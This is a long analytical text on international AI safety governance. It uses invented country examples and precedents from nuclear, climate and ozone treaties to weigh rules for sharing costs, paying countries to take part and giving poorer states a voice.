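A licensing rule can treat countries unequally without naming any of them. Suppose every country must run a recognised testing institute, at a cost of 10 a year, before its companies may release advanced models. If Leader's companies release 20 models a year, the institute adds 0.5 to the cost of each. If Adopter's only developer releases one model a year, the institute adds 10 to its cost, and Adopter may decide it can't afford to develop models at all.

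MIRI's draft treaty has a similar problem. Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, and move it into a monitored facility. It would then have to update its register every 90 days, report planned chip transfers 14 days ahead, and have an agency track AI researchers. A university could own enough chips to fall under these rules. The United States and China would pay for the coalition's central staff, but a country with few specialists would still have to find people to do its own part of the work.

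Nearly 100 countries with little or no nuclear material have a "small quantities protocol" with the IAEA, which spares them most routine nuclear inspections. AI rules could likewise place few requirements on countries with few chips. The exemption should depend on how many chips a country has, not on its income, or companies might move their largest data centres to poor countries to avoid the checks.

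### The nuclear precedent

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the clearest case of an unequal treaty that most of the world joined. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections to check that they comply.

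In return, Article IV affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members that can share equipment and knowledge to do so. Article VI commits all members, including the five, to negotiate "in good faith" toward nuclear disarmament, but it doesn't specify a date or a number of weapons.

The leaders kept these promises unevenly. Many members have received peaceful nuclear technology through the IAEA, but in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with India, which had built nuclear weapons outside the treaty. This weakened the idea that such benefits were a reward for restraint. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, a figure cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But none of the five has disarmed, and some nuclear-armed states are expanding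 their arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian weapons, expired in February 2026.

Despite its unfairness, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, partly because each country gained from its neighbours' restraint. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, along with American security guarantees and the high cost of building a bomb.

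India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India called the treaty discriminatory, but it also had a nuclear-armed China on its border. Pakistan's position depended mostly on India's, and Israel's on its own security. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Only India made unfairness a central public complaint, so these cases offer little support for the view that an unfair treaty soon loses its members.

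Countries have more often expressed discontent from inside the treaty. Brazil has refused a protocol that would give inspectors wider access, and in 2008 it said it would take on new obligations only if disarmament progressed, though it also wanted to protect its uranium technology. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

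Members of the NPT have also failed to agree on a final document at three review conferences in a row, most recently on 22 May 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), American diplomats insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and wanted the conference to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its internationally inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

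Observers disagreed about why the conference failed. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons blamed the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies, and Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) cited differing views on disarmament. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argued that a single regional issue deadlocked each of the three conferences. The details mostly support Goodman, since the 2022 conference failed over a Russian-occupied nuclear plant in Ukraine. But Viet said members also disagreed about other parts of the text. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

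The 2015 failure has more to do with the treaty's original bargain. The NPT at first ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely and, as part of the same package, called for a zone in the Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2015 the United States blocked a proposal for a conference on that zone. By then the countries without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

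An unequal AI agreement might therefore attract many members and still have trouble when it needed stricter inspections. Countries with strong ambitions would be the most likely to stay out. Latecomers would be wise to ask for dated, measurable promises, and to keep the right to renew the agreement until the leading countries have met them.

Under the NPT, countries could give up nuclear weapons and still build power stations, but a limit on AI training restricts a technology that earns money throughout the economy, so more countries may refuse. However, MIRI's draft would also stop the leaders in AI, whereas the NPT let five countries keep their weapons. The draft's procedures are less equal than the NPT's, though. Scher and colleagues compare their council to the IAEA board that oversees nuclear inspections, but that board has 35 members. An amendment to the NPT needs the support of most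 of its parties and binds only those that ratify it.

### Who writes the rules

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, counted how many of the 193 UN member states belonged to seven prominent AI governance efforts outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, 24 to between three and six, 44 to one or two, and 118, mostly in the global South, to none. Draft slides published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, name the seven countries in all of them as Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States.

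The seven countries are the members of the G7. One of the sampled texts was a statement by G7 ministers, so no other country could have been party to all of them. The count of 118 absent countries is more informative, though the method affects it too. The advisory body counted a country only if it had itself co-signed a text, so membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough. It also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two UN General Assembly resolutions, which had much wider support. Still, the 118 included nine of the top 60 AI nations.

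A UN press release quoted by the research institute IISD warned that the effects of AI "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say". More countries have taken part since. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) described the UN's new scientific panel and global dialogue as an attempt to make governance more inclusive, and the New Delhi Declaration drew wide support. But these forums produce advice and voluntary commitments. The 118 countries had no part in the American decision of June 2026 and would have no vote on the council in MIRI's draft.

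The usual argument against including everyone is that it takes too long. Brookings published a case that AI governance should stay decentralised so that governments can adapt quickly and learn as the technology changes. That is a reason not to give one global body all the work, but it doesn't show that two countries should decide for the rest.

The invented programme shows what starting early might be worth. Suppose Leader and Challenger can start now without Adopter, but Adopter resents being excluded and refuses to cooperate, which cuts the programme's effect by a fifth. The three countries' benefit falls from 40 to 32 a year, and the surplus from 16 to 8. Including Adopter restores the full surplus but delays the start by two years.

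| Years from now | Total surplus if two start at once | Total surplus if all three start after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 48 | 64 |

The quick deal is better for the first four years, or for the first ten if the talks take five years instead of two. After that, the inclusive deal is better. The case for a quick deal is therefore strongest when the danger is close and the excluded countries' cooperation matters little.

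Leader and Challenger could also start at once and admit Adopter later. If Adopter began to cooperate fully in year three, the total surplus after six years would be 80. This works only if Adopter believes it will have a real part in revising the terms. They could make their promise of that role more credible by giving their first agreement an expiry date.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a joint project to build human-level AI, modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. A small group of countries set up Intelsat in 1964 under temporary rules that gave the American member 61 per cent of the votes. Permanent rules took effect in 1973 and capped any member's votes at 40 per cent. The United States had a reason to accept the cap, because a global satellite network needed other countries' ground stations and telephone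 traffic. Adopter would have similar leverage if Leader and Challenger needed access to its data centres, but a country with no chips to inspect might wait much longer for a vote.

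## Rules for dividing the cost

The joint programme costs 24 a year and is worth 20 to Leader, 15 to Challenger and 5 to Adopter, so together they have a net gain of 16. Negotiators usually appeal to a principle of fairness when they argue over who should pay the 24.

### Five principles

Under equal shares, every country pays the same amount. Under ability to pay, each pays in proportion to its income. Under the rule often called "polluter pays", each pays for its part in causing the risk, measured by how much of the dangerous activity it carries out. Under the benefit principle, each pays in proportion to what the programme is worth to it. Under equal gain, the payments leave every country better off by the same amount.

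Suppose the three countries have incomes of 30,000, 19,000 and 1,000, and their companies use 70, 25 and 5 per cent of the computing power for training frontier models.

| Principle | Leader pays | Challenger pays | Adopter pays | Gains of Leader, Challenger, Adopter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 8 | 8 | 8 | 12, 7, −3 |
| Ability to pay | 14.4 | 9.12 | 0.48 | 5.6, 5.88, 4.52 |
| Part in causing the risk | 16.8 | 6 | 1.2 | 3.2, 9, 3.8 |
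| Benefit received | 12 | 9 | 3 | 8, 6, 2 |
| Equal gain | 14.67 | 9.67 | −0.33 | 5.33 each |

Equal shares fail because Adopter would pay 8 for something worth 5 to it. The other four divisions leave every country better off in this example, but only the benefit and equal-gain principles do so whenever the programme is worth more than it costs. Under the other two, a country can owe more than the programme is worth to it. For example, if Leader's companies used 85 per cent of the computing power, Leader would owe 20.4 and refuse.

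The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell saw another weakness in ability to pay, which divides a bill without helping anyone decide how large the bill should be (Kesternich, Löschel and Ziegler, 2014, *Negotiating Weights for Burden Sharing Rules among Heterogeneous Parties*). He wanted voters to decide on an expense and its funding together, with taxes that matched each person's benefit. If no division could win everyone's consent, he took that as a sign that the expense was wasteful.

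### Equal gain and the Shapley value

The mathematician John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining also gives the equal-gain division when the parties can pay one another. Nash's solution is the division with the largest product of gains. The gains here always add up to 16, and the product of three numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Three gains of 5.33 give a product of about 152, while the benefit principle's gains of 8, 6 and 2 give 96. Each country therefore pays what the programme is worth to it minus 5.33. Since the programme is worth only 5 to Adopter, the others pay Adopter 0.33.

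Adopter receives a payment under equal gain, despite having the least at stake, because the calculation assumes that nothing happens unless all three countries agree. This assumption makes Adopter's consent as valuable as Leader's. But Leader and Challenger could go ahead without Adopter and gain 11 between them, slightly more than the 10.67 they get under equal gain. They would accept equal gain only if they needed something from Adopter, such as access to its data centres.

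The Shapley value takes into account how much the others need each country. It gives each country the average amount it adds to the group's gain when the countries join one at a time, taken over all six possible orders. A group that can't afford the programme gains nothing. Leader and Adopter gain 1 together, Leader and Challenger gain 11, and all three gain 16.

| Order of joining | Leader adds | Challenger adds | Adopter adds |
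|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, Challenger, Adopter | 0 | 11 | 5 |
| Leader, Adopter, Challenger | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Challenger, Leader, Adopter | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| Challenger, Adopter, Leader | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopter, Leader, Challenger | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Adopter, Challenger, Leader | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 7.33 | 6.83 | 1.83 |

Each country's average is its gain. Subtracting these gains from the countries' benefits of 20, 15 and 5 gives payments of 12.67 for Leader, 8.17 for Challenger and 3.17 for Adopter, which are close to those under the benefit principle. If the programme can't work without Adopter's data centres, Adopter has a veto, and Leader and Challenger gain nothing as a pair. The same steps then give payments of 14.5, 10 and −0.5, which means Adopter receives 0.5 instead of paying.

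### How doubt lowers a country's bill

If Challenger says the programme is worth only 3 to it, the surplus appears to be 4. Equal gain then gives each country 1.33, so Leader pays 18.67, Challenger pays 1.67 and Adopter pays 3.67. Challenger saves 8, and the other two pay 4 more each.

This is reasonable if Challenger sincerely doubts the danger. If it is pretending, it pays 1.67 for something worth 15. The benefit principle is nearly as easy to exploit, since the same claim would cut Challenger's payment from 9 to 2.57.

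Challenger can't lower its bill this way under ability to pay or polluter pays, because neither its income nor its computing power depends on what it claims to believe. But if it sincerely values the programme at 3, it will refuse to pay either 9.12 or 6. Countries that expect bluffing should prefer a formula based on public statistics, while those that expect honest disagreement may need one that takes beliefs into account.

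### Common but differentiated responsibilities

In the UN climate convention of 1992, governments agreed to protect the climate "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". All states share the duty, but how much each owes depends on its means and how much it contributed to the problem. The phrase combines the polluter-pays principle with ability to pay, without specifying how much weight each should get. An annex listed the developed countries, which promised to take the lead.

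The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave countries on that list binding targets, which together would have cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. Other countries had no targets. The division reflected who had caused most of the warming so far, and developing countries argued that their emissions came from meeting basic needs.

The list of countries with targets became outdated. South Korea, Singapore and Qatar grew as rich as many countries with targets but never received any. China's emissions overtook America's in about 2006. Months before Kyoto, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States without also binding developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011. The countries that took on targets for the second period, which began in 2013, produced only about 15 per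 cent of the world's emissions.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country sets its own target. Governments kept the 1992 phrase but added "in the light of different national circumstances". This brought in nearly every country, but the targets need not add up to enough. The old division remains mainly in the rules on money. Developed countries must help developing ones pay, while others, including China, are only encouraged to.

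A list of countries that owe more for AI safety would probably name the United States and China today. China took 14 years to pass the United States in emissions, but a new frontier developer might emerge in two or three. Governments could adopt a test instead of naming countries. For example, the test could be whether any company in a country has trained a model with at least a tenth of the computing power used for that year's largest model. This threshold is relative because a fixed amount of computing power would go out of date as chips improve.

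### Formulas that governments already use

The UN General Assembly divides the organisation's regular budget by a formula that it recalculates every three years. The formula starts with each country's share of world income and reduces that share for countries with heavy foreign debt or low income per person. A country with half the world's average income per person, for example, has its share cut by 40 per cent, and countries above the average make up the difference. No country pays more than 22 per cent of the budget or less than 0.001 per cent.

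Under the UN formula, China's share rose from about 1 per cent in 2000 to about 20 per cent for 2025–2027, and nobody had to decide whether China was still a developing country. If an AI inspectorate cost about €150 million a year, roughly what the IAEA has spent on nuclear inspections, the same formula would have the United States pay €33 million, China €30 million, and the poorest members €1,500 each. If the cost were instead divided by frontier computing power, in Leader's and Challenger's proportions, the two largest charges would be €105 million and €37.5 million.

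For peacekeeping, the five permanent members of the Security Council pay more than their regular shares because of their special responsibility for peace. Their surcharge helps cover discounts for poorer countries and brings the American share to about 26 per cent and the Chinese share to about 24. This could be a precedent for an AI council whose permanent members have a veto. However, the formula doesn't guarantee payment. The US Congress has capped American peacekeeping payments at 25 per cent in most years since the 1990s, and the unpaid difference has accumulated.

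The IAEA starts from the UN formula but calculates contributions for nuclear inspections separately from the rest of its budget. Since the 1970s some poorer states have paid a reduced share of the inspection costs, with richer members covering the gap, though members later agreed to narrow this relief. The agency doesn't bill countries by the number of inspections they receive. Billing that way would give governments a reason to declare fewer facilities, and an AI inspectorate that charged per visit would have the same problem.

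### Whether frontier states owe more

All these formulas rely mostly on ability to pay. The argument for charging frontier states extra is that their developers knowingly create the risk, that whoever knowingly endangers others should pay for precautions, and that a state is responsible for its companies.

Developers clearly create the risk of losing control of a frontier model, but misuse also depends on its users. Computing power is also only a rough measure of danger, because a careless developer with 25 per cent of it may be more dangerous than a careful one with 70 per cent. A formula that counted computing power where it was located might also raise Adopter's share from 5 to 25 per cent if Leader's companies did some of their training in Adopter's data centres. Adopter would then owe 6 and refuse to join.

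The claim that AI developers knowingly create the risk is stronger than the same claim about greenhouse gas emitters. According to Kesternich and colleagues, some philosophers hold that nobody owes compensation for harm they could not have foreseen, and would count emissions only from 1990, when the IPCC published its first report. AI developers cannot call the harm unforeseeable, because in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

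Past activity also matters less in dividing costs for AI than for climate change. One year's carbon dioxide emissions are about 2 per cent of the total since 1850, so it matters greatly whether countries pay for past or present emissions. If the computing power used for training doubles every year, this year's use equals that of all earlier years combined. Countries that started late therefore have less to gain by insisting that past use be counted.

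The main objection to the third premise is that other countries benefit from AI too. But their companies and citizens generally pay for the AI they use, and buying a factory's goods doesn't oblige anyone to pay for its fire doors. Some philosophers argue that those who profit from a harmful activity owe something even if they are not to blame. This argument could justify a modest charge for Adopter and a larger one for Leader, whose companies earn most of the profits.

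Frontier states might answer that private companies make the decisions. But in 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter that had damaged farms in the United States. The United States showed in June 2026 that a government can stop a company from offering a model, though a state has less control over a model that anyone can download.

Most of the harm that people fear from AI has not happened. That is a good reason not to demand compensation for it yet, but a weaker reason not to share the upfront cost of preventing it. When the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the polluter-pays principle in 1972, the principle mainly covered the cost of preventing and controlling pollution. But a country that doubts the danger of AI will naturally think it owes less for prevention.

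The argument supports charging the states that create most of the risk more than they would pay based on income alone, but not every frontier state would necessarily pay more. In the invented example, changing from ability to pay to polluter pays costs Leader another 2.4 and Adopter another 0.72, but saves Challenger 3.12 because it has 38 per cent of the income and only 25 per cent of the frontier computing power. A rival that is behind in the race may therefore support the principle without having to pay more.

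### A levy on frontier developers

Governments could charge the developers directly. If developers in the three countries use 100 units of computing power a year to train frontier models, a levy of 0.24 per unit would raise the full 24. Companies in the three countries would pay 16.8, 6 and 1.2. Governments would not need a yearly vote on foreign contributions to raise the money.

The developers would probably pass some of the cost on to customers. If they passed on half, and 40 per cent of the customers were in Leader, 30 per cent in Challenger and 30 per cent in Adopter, the three countries would bear 13.2, 6.6 and 4.2 respectively. Adopter would pay more than three times what its own companies were billed, but would still have a net gain of 0.8. Blomquist and colleagues argued that safety requirements should not unduly limit the use of AI to reduce poverty, so a levy might need to exempt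 sales to the poorest countries.

A low rate could pay for a lot of testing. For example, 0.1 per cent of Microsoft's planned data-centre spending for one year would be $80 million, eight times the American institute's 2024 allowance.

The European Union already charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income. Companies that make no profit pay nothing. The formula would suit AI poorly because a developer can spend billions on dangerous models while losing money. Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 an EU court annulled the decisions setting their payments because the European Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set the calculation method.

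An international levy can also raise less than expected. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a fund to help poor countries adapt to climate change received 2 per cent of the credits from certain projects that reduced emissions. The fund's income from these credits collapsed when their price did after 2011. A levy on computing power would have to raise enough money even if chips became cheaper and training methods needed fewer of them.

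Developers might also move their training to a country without the levy, so every frontier state would have to charge one. American opposition to global regulation makes an internationally collected levy unlikely for now. Each government could instead charge its own developers and spend the money on testing at home, but adopter states would have no say in the spending. A flat rate per unit of computing power gives developers no reason to be more careful, so the levy would have to add to their safety duties rather than replace them.

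### Why countries favour the rule that suits them

Of the five principles, Leader would pay least under equal shares, Challenger under polluter pays, and Adopter under equal gain. Each may come to believe that the principle that costs it least is also the fairest, a tendency psychologists call self-serving bias.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which pairs of students played the two sides of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both sides read the same evidence and then tried to settle a claim of up to $100,000. Legal costs rose as they argued, and if they failed to settle, a real judge's decision determined what they earned, at $1 for every $10,000.

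In one experiment, some students learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, and others learned afterwards. Those who knew beforehand failed to settle in 28 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for the others. The two sides' guesses about the judge's award differed by about $18,600 when they knew beforehand and $6,900 when they didn't. Students who knew their side had apparently given more weight to evidence that helped it. Since everyone read the same file, the experimenters could show that this bias caused many of the failures.

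Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues (2010), in *A Fair Share*, looked for a similar pattern in opinions about climate policy. In late 2009 they surveyed 909 Americans online and 1,264 residents of four Chinese cities. Each person chose between two policies four times. The policies differed in their rule for sharing the cost of a 60 per cent cut in global emissions and in their cost to the person's household. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much a household would pay each year to have one rule instead of the average of all four.

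| Countries pay according to | Share for the group including the US | Share for the group including China | What Americans would pay for the rule | What Chinese would pay for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical emissions | 67% | 18% | −$9 | $141 |
| Emissions above an equal right per person | 55% | 38% | −$22 | −$78 |
| Income | 47% | 29% | $9 | $90 |
| Current emissions | 42% | 40% | $22 | −$154 |

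The Chinese respondents ranked the rules in exact order of their cost to China, with the cheapest first. The Americans preferred the two rules that were cheapest for the United States, but they disliked equal rights per person more than historical emissions, even though the historical emissions rule would have cost their country more. Americans with a university degree favoured the cheapest rule more strongly than those without one, so education didn't reduce the bias. The payments were hypothetical and the Chinese sample left out rural people, so the order of the rules is more reliable than the amounts.

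The preferences could also reflect national ideas of fairness. Kriss, Loewenstein and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Behind the veil of ignorance* by asking 332 American students in Pittsburgh and 292 Chinese students in Beijing how two parties should divide a cost. When the parties were the United States and China and the problem was climate change, the Americans thought China should pay 41.7 per cent, and the Chinese said 26.3 per cent.

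Other students saw the same incomes and growth rates, but were told they belonged to "Country A" and "Country B", which had to build a dam. The American students assigned 33.9 per cent of the cost to Country B, which had China's figures, and the Chinese students assigned it 33.6 per cent. In a third version, about two farmers, the difference between the American and Chinese students was again too small to be statistically significant. Kriss and colleagues concluded that self-interest caused the disagreement. But the researchers had changed the problem as well as the names, so students may also have left out things they knew about climate change, such as which country had emitted more in the past.

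Professionals appear to behave in much the same way. In 2004 Lange, Löschel and colleagues emailed a survey to 1,695 people involved in climate policy, and 230 took part. *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations* compares the rules these respondents expected each major party to support with estimates of what each rule would cost that party. In most cases the expected support matched the party's financial interest.

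Respondents did not always expect governments to support the rules that would cost them least. Ability to pay was among the cheapest rules for the United States in the cost estimates, which assumed rapid growth in developing countries, but only 30 per cent of respondents expected the United States to support it strongly. About half expected the European Union to support exempting poor countries, even though this would raise its own costs. The survey measured other people's impressions of these positions, and only 14 per cent of those contacted replied.

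Respondents judged their own side's motives more generously than the other side did. Among EU respondents, 52 per cent said that material self-interest played an important part in the EU's position, compared with 71 per cent of developing-country respondents. For the developing countries' position, the figures were 97 per cent among EU respondents and 75 per cent among developing-country respondents. A later version of the study, *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (Lange, Löschel and colleagues, 2009), points out that self-serving arguments about equity may be deliberate tactics as well as unconscious bias. Better information might correct a bias, but a negotiator who knowingly picks a convenient principle already has that information.

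*Citizens' perceptions of justice in international climate policy* (Schleich, Dütschke and colleagues, 2014) found more agreement. It surveyed over 3,300 people in China, Germany and the United States, and respondents in all three countries ranked the general principles in the same order: responsibility for the problem, ability to pay, equal rights per person, and equal percentage cuts. Carlsson and colleagues split responsibility into past and current emissions and found that people in each country preferred the version that was cheaper for their country. The two results may be compatible, since people can agree that polluters should pay and still disagree about which emissions to count.

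Inequality can make cooperation harder even when everyone has the same goal. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues divided 240 students in Germany into groups of six. Each student started with €40, and each group had to collect €120 over ten rounds or face a 50 per cent chance that everyone would lose their remaining money. In half the groups, three players had to pay €12 each over the first three rounds while the other three paid nothing.

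When players could not announce what they planned to pay, five of ten equal groups reached the target, but only two of ten unequal groups did. When they could, seven equal groups and six unequal groups reached it. In the successful unequal groups, the richer players tended to pay more early on, which made up for the difference. Ten groups per version is a small sample, but the results suggest that an early payment from Leader might persuade the others to contribute.

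### Mixed formulas and early decisions

In a related experiment on the lawsuit, students listed the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining, and the share that failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 per cent. Telling students about the bias did not help in the same way, because they expected it in their opponents but didn't correct their own judgments. Leader's negotiators could try the exercise by writing down the best arguments against equal shares. The exercise takes little effort, but it can't remove a real conflict of interest, and negotiators also have to answer to governments that haven't done it.

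Countries can also combine several principles. Suppose Leader prefers equal shares, Challenger prefers polluter pays and Adopter prefers equal gain, and they agree to average the payments under the three rules. Leader would pay 13.16 and gain 6.84, Challenger would pay 7.89 and gain 7.11, and Adopter would pay 2.96 and gain 2.04. All three would gain, although Adopter would have refused equal shares alone.

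The countries would still argue about the weights, but each concession would be smaller. Replacing equal shares with polluter pays would cost Leader 8.8, while moving a tenth of the weight from equal shares to polluter pays would cost it 0.88. They would need to agree on the list of principles before negotiating the weights, or each country would have a reason to propose a more extreme principle in its own favour.

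Before Kyoto, the European Union used a mixture of rules to divide a planned 10 per cent cut in emissions among its members. It treated households on an equal basis per person, made allowances for countries with heavy industry, and set quotas for renewable electricity. Kesternich and colleagues note that the final targets differed from the formula's results, but that participants found the formula useful in reaching a deal. The members already shared courts and a common budget, so rival powers may find such a deal harder to reach.

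Kesternich and colleagues also surveyed people who had taken part in the 2010 and 2011 UN climate talks. A broad majority favoured combining several rules but disagreed about the weights. Respondents agreed more about ability to pay than about blame. Ability to pay was also the second choice of both Americans and Chinese in the survey by Carlsson and colleagues. It would be a sensible starting point for AI, with a surcharge for frontier computing power. In the invented example, ability to pay by itself leaves all three countries with gains between 4.5 and 5.9.

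Another remedy is to choose a rule before anyone knows what it will cost them. Governments don't know who will lead in AI ten years from now, so Leader and Challenger could agree today to divide future bills in proportion to each country's frontier computing power at the time. Both would still know who they are today, and Kriss and colleagues did not propose that real negotiators try to forget it.

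Suppose each country thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of holding 70 per cent of the computing power by then, and otherwise expects to hold 25 per cent. Each then expects to pay an average of 52 per cent of the bill, or 12.48. Both would accept, since the programme is worth 20 to one and 15 to the other. Their overconfidence prevented a deal when they were bargaining over the race, but here it makes each willing to pay more than half the bill. The agreement would be most at risk when the first bill arrived and the country that owed more tried to change the formula.

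## Paying countries to take part

Some countries would lose from a safety programme even if they paid nothing towards it. Suppose the joint programme prevents nothing unless Adopter admits inspectors to its data centres, and the inspections cost Adopter 7 a year in idle machines and lost customers. The programme is worth only 5 a year to Adopter, so Adopter would lose 2 a year by agreeing. Leader and Challenger would gain 11 between them after paying the 24, so they can afford to pay Adopter to take part.

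### Three kinds of side payment

Leader and Challenger could repay Adopter's incremental cost, the extra cost of following the programme's rules, and add a reward for joining. Or they could offer access to something denied to non-members, such as Leader's best model. Suppose that access is worth 6 to Adopter and costs Leader 1 to provide.

| Offer to Adopter | Adopter's gain from joining | Combined gain of Leader and Challenger | What the payers must be able to withhold |
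|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2, so it refuses | 0 | |
| Repayment of 7 | 5 | 4 | The next instalment, if Adopter turns inspectors away |
| Repayment of 7 and a reward of 3 | 8 | 1 | The reward, if Adopter stays out or leaves |
| Access worth 6 | 4 | 10 | The model, from every country that stays out |

Adopter would accept any payment above 2, so repaying the full 7 is generous. But Leader can check a bill for idle machines, while it can't check how much Adopter really values safety. A reward isn't tied to a bill, so the two sides have to negotiate its size. If the payers hand over the whole reward when Adopter signs, they also lose their leverage over what it does afterwards.

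Access to AI models is the cheapest of these incentives because software costs little to copy. It works only if countries that don't join cannot get a comparable model elsewhere. If Adopter would gain 4 by joining but can download a free model worth 5 to it, it will stay out.

### The Multilateral Fund

The best-documented success is the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay poorer ones to stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer. When governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, they gave developing countries ten extra years to comply but no dependable funding. China and India, which expected to make many more refrigerators, stayed out. In London in 1990, governments created the fund with $160 million for its first three years. With China and India in mind, they promised up to $80 million more if other countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

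The donors split the bill using a version of the UN's budget formula. The recipients are developing countries whose yearly use of the main chemicals was below 0.3 kilograms per person. The fund pays only their incremental costs, which its staff and experts calculate for each project. Here is how that might work for an invented refrigerator factory that uses 50,000 kilograms a year of CFCs, the best-known of the banned chemicals.

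| Step | Amount ($) |
|---|---|
| New equipment | 1,000,000 |
| Less the part that only enlarges the factory | −200,000 |
| Plus dearer chemicals for a limited period | +150,000 |
| Less savings from the new process | −50,000 |
| Incremental cost | 900,000 |
| Less 30 per cent, the share owned by a company from a rich country | −270,000 |
| Grant | 630,000 |

The grant comes to $12.60 per kilogram, just under the $13.76 limit that the fund's Executive Committee set for household refrigerators in 1995. The committee also refused to pay for converting any production capacity installed after 25 July of that year. Without a cut-off date, a company could have built a factory just to be paid to convert it.

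The committee has 14 members, seven from donor countries and seven from recipients. They normally decide by consensus. If they had to vote, a decision would need two thirds of all votes and a majority within each group, so donors could not impose terms, or recipients approve their own funding, without support from the other group.

Donors have contributed more than $4 billion since 1991 and agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Developing countries had ended almost all their production and use of CFCs by 2010, but it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the money. Members also stopped buying CFCs from non-members in 1990, and later stopped buying products containing them, so a country that stayed out lost customers as well as grants. Meanwhile, industry was developing affordable substitutes.

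Payment didn't prevent all cheating. In 1999 the committee agreed to give China $150 million over about ten years to shut down its CFC production. In 2018 scientists reported that worldwide emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after Chinese authorities cracked down. The scientists detected the violation by sampling the air at distant stations, a method that would not detect a secret AI training run.

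An AI fund could use the same calculation for some safety measures. It could pay for inspectors' visits, secure equipment and the hours a data centre stands idle, but not for new chips that the owner wanted anyway. The method doesn't work for compensating countries for the progress they give up. A factory owner who switches refrigerants still sells refrigerators, but a country that gives up training a model has no model to sell, and the fund would have to estimate the profit from something that was never built.

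### What climate donors promised and delivered

In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries deal with climate change. By the OECD's count, they reached $83.3 billion in 2020 and passed the goal two years late, with $115.9 billion in 2022. In 2024 governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. Many developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion a year, and India's delegate called the result an "optical illusion".

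The two sides also disagree about how much the donors have already paid. The OECD's total counts loans at their full value, and loans made up about two thirds of the public money in 2022. If a country borrows $100 million on easy terms and saves $30 million compared with an ordinary loan, the donors can report $100 million, but the borrower may reasonably say that it received $30 million. The charity Oxfam, which valued loans roughly by how much the borrower saved, put the real value of the 2022 total at no more than $35 billion.

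Climate donors took on a much larger task than the ozone fund did, because replacing a country's power stations costs far more than replacing its refrigerants. They also promised a joint total without agreeing on each country's share, so when the total fell short, every donor could blame the others. An AI fund would avoid that problem if its members fixed their shares in advance. It would also need rules for valuing loans and donated computing power. Without them, a company could report a donation of $10 million in computing time at list price, even if the time would have gone unsold.

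### Paying to secure a rival's weapons

The United States has also paid a former rival to protect itself. As the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Congress added several billion dollars over the next two decades. By the early 2010s, the programme had helped deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads and destroy around 900 long-range missiles, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the nuclear weapons they inherited.

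The Americans mostly supplied equipment and contractors instead of cash, and had the right to check how the recipients used them. This made the aid harder to divert, but critics in Congress complained that Russia could spend the money it saved on new weapons. The same could happen if Leader paid 10 to protect Challenger's models from theft. If Challenger would have spent 4 on this anyway, the payment would add only 6 to security spending and free up 4 for Challenger to spend on training.

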